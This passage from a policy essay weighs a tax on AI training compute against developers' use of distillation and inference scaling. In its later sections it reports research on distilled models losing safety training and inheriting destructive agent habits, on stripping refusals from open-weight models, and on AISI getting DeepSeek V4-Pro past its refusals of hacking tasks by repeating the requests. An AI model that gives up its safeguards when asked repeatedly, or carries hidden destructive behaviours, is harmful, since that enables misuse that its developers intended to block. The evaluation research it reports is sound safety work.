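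The results depend heavily on the tenfold saving. If distillation cuts compute only threefold, training a student takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The tax on it is then $33 million if the teacher is untaxed, or $43 million if it is one of ten students.

The calculation also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher for its students. Suppose the student has one-tenth of the teacher's parameters and is trained on the same text as the teacher. Computing the teacher's probabilities for all of that text takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as the student's own training. That adds $33 million to the developer's compute bill. The developer also owes another $33 million in tax if the law counts this compute as training, but no tax on it if the law counts it as inference.

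In that case the levy makes distillation more attractive. Without the levy, the student costs $43 million, or 43 percent of the price of training from scratch. With the levy, it costs $53 million including tax, or 27 percent of the $200 million for a model trained from scratch. If the teacher instead generates only a small amount of text, the student costs about 10 percent as much as a model trained from scratch, with or without the levy. The levy still doubles the saving, from $90 million to $180 million, which could persuade a developer to accept a somewhat weaker model.

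### Teachers that nobody has taxed

Each of these sums changes when the teacher's training is not taxed. The developer then owes $10 million per student, so it can avoid 90 percent of the tax with a single distilled model.

Unless the law applies retroactively, developers could use models trained before the tax took effect as untaxed teachers. They would have a reason to finish their largest training runs before that date. The companies that already owned the best models would benefit most.

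This advantage fades as the teacher ages. A student rarely ends up much better than its teacher, so an old teacher is little help to a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world. The tax saving also shrinks. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, then after two years a model equal to the old teacher takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. Even if the student's compute falls just as fast, using the old teacher then saves only $10 million in tax, down from $90 million.

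A foreign teacher model is a more lasting problem. A company could train its largest model in a country without the tax and then distill it at home, or a developer could learn from a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The data that has to cross the border is small: the 4 billion tokens needed to distill R1 would fit on an ordinary USB stick. If the teacher is instead taxed at home, foreign competitors can learn from the leading developer's model without paying any of its $100 million tax.

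Pistillo and Villalobos describe a third possibility, in which a developer trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student small enough to stay below the legal threshold. Under a levy that applied only above 10^26 FLOP, the developer would owe nothing on a student that needed 10^25. It would still owe tax on the teacher if the levy covered every large run, released or not, so this works only if the tax office fails to find the run or the law exempts it as research. A run that large would be hard to hide because it occupies so many chips for months.

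### Disputes over learning from competitors' models

A developer without a large teacher model can distill a competitor's, and in 2026 this became a dispute between the American and Chinese governments. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) of violating its terms of service through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

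Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI made a further accusation on September 30, saying it had traced much of a campaign, which began in July, to people linked to Moonshot. The article also cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had extensively used outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

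The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the American companies of training their own models on other people's work without permission.

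The American government has sided with its companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo in which science adviser Michael Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) (Caixin Global, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

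The United States had made more threats than it had carried out by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Technical defenses may have had more effect. Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the volume of data taken in suspected campaigns by 90 to 99 percent, but outsiders can't easily check that figure.

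It is still unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and everyone quoted here has an interest in the answer. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap with American companies. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

Distillation probably supplied too little text to replace most of the developers' training. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is plenty for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills, but only about half a percent of the 18 trillion tokens assumed above for Qwen2.5. A levy would still apply to the compute used to train on the rest.

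The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a source who says that better safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. People familiar with Moonshot expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the distillation safeguards would affect post-training and intermediate releases sooner, while the chip restrictions would greatly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

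## Spending compute at the time of use

A developer can also train a weaker model and use more compute on each task when running it. This is inference scaling, and a tax on training compute doesn't cover it. The economic model used earlier assumed that developers could smoothly substitute inference compute for training compute. In practice, the substitution relies on a few techniques, which replace a lot of training on some tasks and none on others.

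### Four ways to use more compute on a task

The simplest way to spend more compute at the time of use is to let a reasoning model write a longer chain of steps. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute as one of 1,000. The extra tokens help only if the model can use them to break a problem down and correct its mistakes. Developers train models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the chains that reach the right answer. OpenAI brought the technique into commercial use with its o1 model in late 2024.

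A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 460 give 99 percent. The developer then needs a way to pick out the correct attempt. Automatic tests can do this for computer programs, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. For most other work, the developer has to take a majority vote among the answers or use a verifier, a second model trained to score them.

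The formula applies to a single problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying it to a model's average success rate overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 1 percent, so the formula predicts that it will solve 63 percent of the set after 100 attempts. It would actually solve 43 percent, and more attempts could never raise that above half.

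In search, a verifier scores the steps of partial solutions, and the system extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained such a verifier for Google's PaLM 2 model, and also trained the model to revise its own answers. Revision worked better on easier problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right, while search or fresh attempts helped more on harder ones. By choosing the method according to the difficulty of the question, they did as well as simple best-of-many selection with about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute they used to estimate difficulty.

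Finally, several agents can work on one task. One copy of a model might plan, others carry out parts of the plan, and another check the results. This works only if the task divides into separate parts that can be combined without losing track of errors. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) discuss similar arrangements in *Trading off compute in training and inference* but found too little data to measure how much training these arrangements could replace. The measurements below don't cover teams of agents.

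### Measured exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to results from models of several sizes to estimate how much extra inference a smaller model needed to match a larger one. The table gives their estimates for the board game Hex and for programming problems.

| Task and method | Increase in inference per task | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex with search, weak play | about 40 times | 10 times |
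| Hex with search, strong play | about 13 times | about 40 times |
| Programming, ten answers allowed | about 28 times | 10 times |
| Programming, unlimited answers | 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is the least reliable, and Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in it. They had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems, further attempts eventually stopped improving the results.

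From these cases they estimated that, on most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference would generally replace about nine-tenths of the training. On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times more would replace about 99 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos later gave regulators similar estimates. They wrote that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually cuts training by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that ten times more inference is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training. All these figures rest largely on the 2023 analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support. Pistillo and Villalobos do cite some newer coding results, in which a thousandfold increase in inference was equivalent to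 more than a hundredfold increase in training.

Snell and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They gave a small model extra inference until it used as much total compute as a model 14 times larger, and tested both on competition mathematics. How much extra inference the small model gets depends on how heavily people will use it. If both models train on D_train tokens and the large one will write D_use tokens over its life, the small one can use

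k = 14 + 39 · D_train / D_use

times as much inference as usual for the same total. The 14 is the small model's saving on each token it writes, and the second term is its saving on training. When the two token counts are equal, k is 53. A 100 percent levy on training doubles the second term and raises k to 92. If the model will write ten times as many tokens as it trained on, the levy raises k only from 18 to 22.

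Snell and colleagues found that extra inference often beat the larger model when D_use was small. When D_use was larger, extra inference still did better on easy questions but worse on harder ones. On the hardest questions, it helped very little at any budget. PaLM 2 is an old model, and they had to train it specially to revise and verify. Later models do both much better.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems, once the researchers had chosen the best way to use its inference compute. The best way varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Competition mathematics is close to the ideal case for this approach because its answers are short and either right or wrong.

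*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared public test results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70 percent on the GPQA science test, leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP generated 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP generated 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

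The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both models had the usual balance between parameters and training text, the one with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, and 14 times more tokens would take about 4.5 times more compute. That would be a better trade-off than Villalobos and Atkinson expected. But the comparison mixes models from different companies and dates, and the training compute of most closed models is itself an estimate.

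Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one took nine times more compute to train, and it scored higher at any given number of tokens. It also gained about five times more from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench. A developer that cuts training may therefore also get less from extra inference on the tasks where it most needs that inference.

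Developers can reduce that loss by planning for inference from the start. Roberts and colleagues trained small models on far more text than usual and compared them with larger models trained with the same amount of compute. Every model also had the same inference budget, so the smaller ones could make more attempts per question. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9 percent in 27 attempts each, while the best conventionally trained model, with 901 million parameters, solved 18.4 percent in one. A levy per FLOP would charge the same for training either model, so this method gets more capability out of each taxed operation. The evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes a checker that can always identify the correct answer.

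### Where the exchange stops

More attempts don't help if every attempt fails. This is why the small model failed on the hardest questions in the experiment by Snell and colleagues, and it fits the condition in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* that the task be easy enough. Writing for longer also can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a chemical's boiling point, unless the model can look it up. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that need specific knowledge from their general estimate.

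An imperfect verifier lowers the limit on what extra attempts can achieve, because more attempts also produce more wrong answers that happen to score well. Snell and colleagues first tried a verifier trained on a public set of human judgments and found that even simply picking the highest-scoring of many answers exploited its errors. Villalobos and Atkinson saw the same effect in programming, where accuracy leveled off when the system could submit only ten of its attempts but kept rising when it could submit them all.

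Combining techniques doesn't always overcome these limits. Search and repeated sampling both work by running the model many times, so using them together may add little. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute where checking outputs takes a lot of resources.

Ord gives an example at the edge of that range, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla considers this less of a worry, because test scores leveled off at some number of tokens in every period studied. The two roughly agree on the rate. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 16,000 times more inference, close to Ord's figure. They disagree about whether a model could use that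 much inference productively.

The limit has risen over time. Ruiloba Portilla found that on most of the tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores leveled off. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A tax designer can't assume that the limit will be the same in two years.

### How many queries the saving pays for

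Even where the exchange works, a developer saves on training once and pays for inference on every query. Suppose it cuts training from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and makes up the loss by raising inference from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per query. It saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP and spends an extra 9 × 10^15 on each query. With a levy at rate t on training alone, it breaks even at

queries = (1 + t) · (9 × 10^25) / (9 × 10^15)

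The developer breaks even at 10 billion queries without a levy and at 20 billion with a levy of 100 percent. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, it saves $90 million on training without the levy or $180 million with it, and each query costs it 1 cent instead of a tenth of a cent.

A popular product can reach ten billion queries quickly. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At that volume, the extra inference would use up the saving in four days, or eight with the levy, and would cost about $8 billion over a year. A levy of 1 percent would extend the four days by about an hour. For the saving to cover a full year of extra inference, the levy would have to be about 9,000 percent.

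The example also assumes that developers can trade training compute for inference compute at the favorable end of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for ordinary language tasks. If each query needed 30 times more inference instead of 10, the saving would pay for about 3 billion queries, or 6 billion with the levy. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that raising inference to stay below a training threshold may be uneconomic for this reason.

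Large developers often want to do the opposite, spending more compute on training so that they need less for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that 300 million people each requesting a thousand tokens a day for a year would use ten times as much compute as it takes to train a model the size of GPT-3. A company with that many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer, which makes each answer cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found that companies increasingly do this, with models shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. For a mass product, this commercial pressure is much stronger than the opposing pressure from a tax on training.

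A levy could matter more if only some queries need extra inference. Suppose the smaller model answers 99 percent of prompts as well as the larger one, and the developer uses ten times more inference only on the remaining 1 percent. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the extra inference would use up the saving on training after 400 days without the levy and 800 days with it. Companies often replace their models within about a year, so cutting training might be worthwhile even without a levy, and a levy would strengthen the case. However, the 1 percent may include the questions that extra inference helps with least.

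Developers can also pass the cost of extra inference on to customers. According to Ord, OpenAI already charged ten times more for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference. A law firm or drug company might pay a few dollars for a better answer, but the provider of a free chatbot has to keep the cost per answer very low.

Trading training compute for inference compute works best for a developer with a few valuable tasks and a reliable way to check the results. Suppose a mathematics institute trains a model with 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26, and uses 10^20 FLOP on each formal proof instead of 10^15. That is five orders of magnitude more inference compute for three orders of magnitude less training compute, which is at the favorable end of the range for such tasks. Each proof now costs $100, and the saving on training pays for a million of them, or two million with the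 levy. An institute that wants a thousand proofs would save far more on training than it spends on proofs, with or without the levy. A levy gives such a developer little extra reason to switch, because the developer would hardly consider the larger training run anyway.

### Inference that feeds training

Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment, when a model works on a user's request, and inference during training, when a model produces training material for itself or another model. Inference at deployment uses compute for every query. Inference during training uses compute once, like the rest of training, and its benefits remain in the finished weights, so the limit on the number of queries doesn't apply to it.

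Reinforcement learning is the most common example. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A developer can also have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, then test them and train the next model on the best ones. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on text from many runs of o1, and that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

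Repeating this process is called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer uses extra inference to make a model perform better, trains a new model to reach the same level without the extra inference, and starts again with the new model. DeepMind used this method in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch. The program played 25,000 games against itself using search, which ran its neural network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of each game, and repeated the cycle.

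After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. With the search switched off, the network still rated 3,055, which is professional level. It had learned to choose in one step many of the moves that had once needed a long search.

Nobody has publicly shown the same sustained improvement with a general language model. Unlike Go, most written work has no clear rules or undisputed winner. Ord lists several ways the process could fail, such as an early plateau or a need for larger models at each step. Ruiloba Portilla sees only indirect signs of the process in public data. The cost of running one broad set of tests fell 73-fold per year in the median trend, with huge variation, so high-quality reasoning text is becoming much cheaper to produce. That would help a developer trying this method, but it doesn't show that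 anyone has made it work.

The tax a developer owes depends heavily on whether the law counts this inference as training compute. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts for each one it keeps, and trains once on the kept attempt. For each kept token, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six. If the law treats generation as ordinary inference, the developer owes nothing on 77 percent of the compute. Ord reads the European Union's AI Act as counting inference during training toward its compute threshold. A tax law could do the same, but a company could still avoid some of the tax by saving answers it had generated for paying customers and training on them later.

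A levy that did cover reinforcement learning might make inference at deployment more attractive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines a comparison that Ord made in another essay, using OpenAI's published charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is right to be cautious about this estimate, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods since o1 have probably improved the returns to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

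### A shift that needed no levy

OpenAI moved compute away from pre-training before any government taxed training compute. Each earlier full version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* That would cost $1 billion at the illustrative price. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

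Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the arrival of reasoning models. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New methods then improved post-training so much that a model could match an older one with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. A 100 percent tax on the final training run would have fallen from $202 million to $22 million.

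Inference uses up some of that saving in training compute, since reasoning models write much longer answers. OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic's models for programming, and this was the quickest way to improve. Applying the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training data than the company had. Avoiding a tax played no part in the decision, but if one had been in force, its supporters might easily have credited it with the change.

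The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A tax that also covered experiments would therefore probably have collected more in 2025, the year GPT-5 was released, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train.

Epoch AI also expected the fall to be temporary. Post-training compute could grow rapidly because it started at about 1 percent of pre-training compute. If it grew tenfold every four months, which is one estimated rate, it would match pre-training in eight months, and any further growth would make the whole training run substantially larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

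According to a November 2026 update to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Inference has also been getting cheaper for any fixed level of capability. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year, though this may overstate progress because small models often do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

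If a developer replaced some training with inference to avoid a levy, much of the extra cost per query could disappear within a year or two. Training an equally capable larger model would also get cheaper over that period, so the number of queries at which the two approaches cost the same would rise only if inference costs fell faster than training costs.

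## Whether the shift lowers danger or moves it

A developer that uses any of these methods may still get a model as capable as the one it would have trained without the tax. The danger then depends on who can use the model and whether anyone can stop them. It also depends on whether the concern is misuse (people using a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack) or loss of control (a model acting in harmful ways its developer didn't intend).

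### More developers and a faster frontier

Better algorithms make a given capability cheaper for everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending produces a better model, so the largest spenders advance too.

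Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each training run, a follower spends $10 million, and both use methods that improve threefold a year. The follower reaches the leader's current capability after 25 months, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute at that point.

Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the time between a leader discovering a dangerous capability and others gaining it the critical period. During that time, the leader could use its model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is the best argument that efficiency need not increase danger, but it depends on defense being possible. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

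A levy can change the length of the critical period. If both developers keep their budgets and pay a 100 percent levy, both reach the capability 7.6 months later and the period stays at 25 months. If the follower is exempt because it is small or foreign, it reaches the capability on the same date as it would without the levy, but the leader discovers it 7.6 months later, so the critical period shrinks to about 18 months. The capability then exists for less time before it spreads, which is a benefit, but defenders also have less time to study it.

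If the tax prompts developers to find better methods, the capability also spreads sooner. An untaxed follower that could use those methods would reach the leader's present capability in 20 months instead of 25, assuming the fourfold annual gain estimated earlier from energy prices.

This calculation assumes constant spending, equally good methods and no access to anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all three assumptions can fail. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's capabilities spread immediately and irreversibly. Followers also narrow the gap when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a disaster, a follower's model with that skill is just as dangerous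 however far the leader has advanced.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on how quickly capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier analysis of older models put the lag at three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag varies by skill and is about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

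The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short tasks that test particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months.

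These lags are much shorter than the 25 months in the example, partly because followers can read leaders' research and learn from their models' outputs. Better algorithms are therefore only one reason capabilities spread so quickly, and a tax that left algorithms unchanged would not stop that spread. AISI also cautions that when its comparison ended, no open-weight model had matched the large advances it saw in closed models in April 2026.

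### What happens if a levy ends

More efficient methods invented under a tax remain available after it ends. Developers could then apply them to much larger training runs, and capability might jump because of the performance effect.

Suppose a 100 percent levy lasts two years, and a developer has a fixed budget of $100 million for each training run, tax included. The levy halves the compute the developer can buy. If it has no effect on methods, repeal doubles the developer's compute, returning it to the level it would have reached without the levy. At a threefold annual gain, this doubling is a jump equal to 7.6 months of progress, which might arrive with the next model.

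If the levy had sped up the search for better methods, repeal could leave the developer ahead of where it would have been without the levy. If methods improved fourfold each year, they would be 16 times better after two years, compared with 9 times at the old rate. Repeal at that point would give the developer 1.8 times as much effective compute as it would otherwise have had, putting it about six months ahead. If the levy stayed in place, the faster improvement would make up for the lost compute after about two years and five months.

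A tax on training alone would make such a jump easier, because developers could keep buying chips for inference. Many of those chips can also train models, so developers could switch them to training soon after repeal. A tax on all compute would probably leave developers with fewer chips to switch.

The jump could also be smaller than these figures. Researchers who can afford only small runs will tend to find methods that work in small runs, and Sanderson and colleagues' experiments showed that some of the gains from such methods shrank as models grew. Nobody has yet repealed a levy on training compute, so any estimate of the jump rests on arithmetic and assumptions.

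### Small models for everyday work

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz prefers taxing training runs, at a rate that rises with their size, to taxing each request to a language model. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who proposed the per-request tax to discourage people from running models in loops without supervision. Mowshowitz argues that this tax would encourage developers to train the most powerful model possible, so that each request is worth the tax. Under a tax on training, he expects people to use smaller, less dangerous models for everyday tasks, and anyone avoiding the tax would probably do so "in ways that we are likely to prefer."

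Small models can do more everyday work than they once could. RedMonk (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 15 percent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, in July 2023, and that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model released in May 2026 scored 93 percent. A business that needs this sort of reasoning has little reason to pay for a much larger model.

However, Zvi's argument works only if small models replace large ones. A developer that spreads the tax on a teacher model over ten distilled students still trains the teacher. Any danger from the large model remains, and there are also ten smaller models.

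Whether distilled models are dangerous depends partly on which skills they inherit. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, offers some evidence. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over a target, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 cases on average.

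The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. If this is right, a model's safeguards can keep some dangerous skills from reaching models trained on its outputs.

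There is little evidence for this explanation. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its improvement to distillation, and a gap of several months would leave it behind the newest American models even without distillation. Kimi K3 is also weak evidence about small student models, since Tunguz gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. And a company that distills its own model can switch the filters off.

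### Safeguards that students lose

There is more consistent evidence that students lose some of their teachers' safeguards, or some they already had. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a systematic weakening of safety training in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation can cause this even when the training examples are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became more useful after training on ordinary instructions, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Those experiments trained only a small set of added parameters, so the size of the effect might differ in full training.

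One explanation is that a student learns its teacher's explicit reasoning without the implicit limits that keep the teacher's answers safe, as happened in *DART* (2026). Distillation may also amplify a teacher's minor weaknesses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to make the students harder to trick in several languages. The students became less safe, even though attempts to trick o1-mini itself worked only 3.1 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that this amplification was one of several causes.

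Inspecting the training data may not reveal such problems. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents that learned from a teacher with destructive habits that did not show in the training data. The students became more likely to choose destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, but they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. A teacher trained to misbehave only after a trigger did not pass that behavior on. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters.

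Distillation does not inevitably reduce safety. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that a teacher good at recognizing hazards can make its student safer. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a distillation method designed for safety. Its teacher refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned the safety features without refusing harmless requests. The DART researchers added a stage that audits and repairs the student, and the repaired student was more accurate and less toxic than the original model. Careful developers can use methods like these, but a tax on training compute gives them no reason to.

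The loss of refusals matters most when a company controls access to its model. People who download an open-weight model can often remove its refusal training, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI repeated the requests a few times until the model complied.

Small models are also easier to run privately. A student model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming computer. Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, which is more than 17 H100 chips can hold. A tax that encourages small models therefore moves some AI use from data centers to machines that nobody monitors. This hardly matters for drafting letters, but if a model can help with a serious attack, nobody can detect the misuse or withdraw the model.

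### Fewer copies and higher running costs

Inference scaling has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes a capable model expensive to use. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more inference to reach the same capability, those chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The model's immediate impact would then be smaller. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study them before businesses adopted them widely.

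A levy would have only a little of this effect. In the earlier example with a fixed target, a 100 percent levy raises inference per query by 41 percent, so the same chips can handle 29 percent fewer queries at once.

High running costs also make stolen or published weights less useful, because whoever has them must still pay for inference. Heavy use usually happens in data centers, where the operator has customer records and can notice suspicious activity. But Ord notes that inference, unlike a large training run, doesn't need one enormous site. Developers can spread it over many smaller ones, which makes it harder to monitor.

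The largest exception is someone who needs only a few successes. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. These prices might discourage a company from running an agent for every employee, but not a criminal from trying one attack.

### Capability that depends on the user's budget

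If users can get more capability from a model by spending more on inference, a test with a small token budget can make the model look safer than it is. AISI investigated this in 2026 by giving models many more tokens than testers usually allow.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March and based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models performed better with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, as the simple economic model assumed for inference. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

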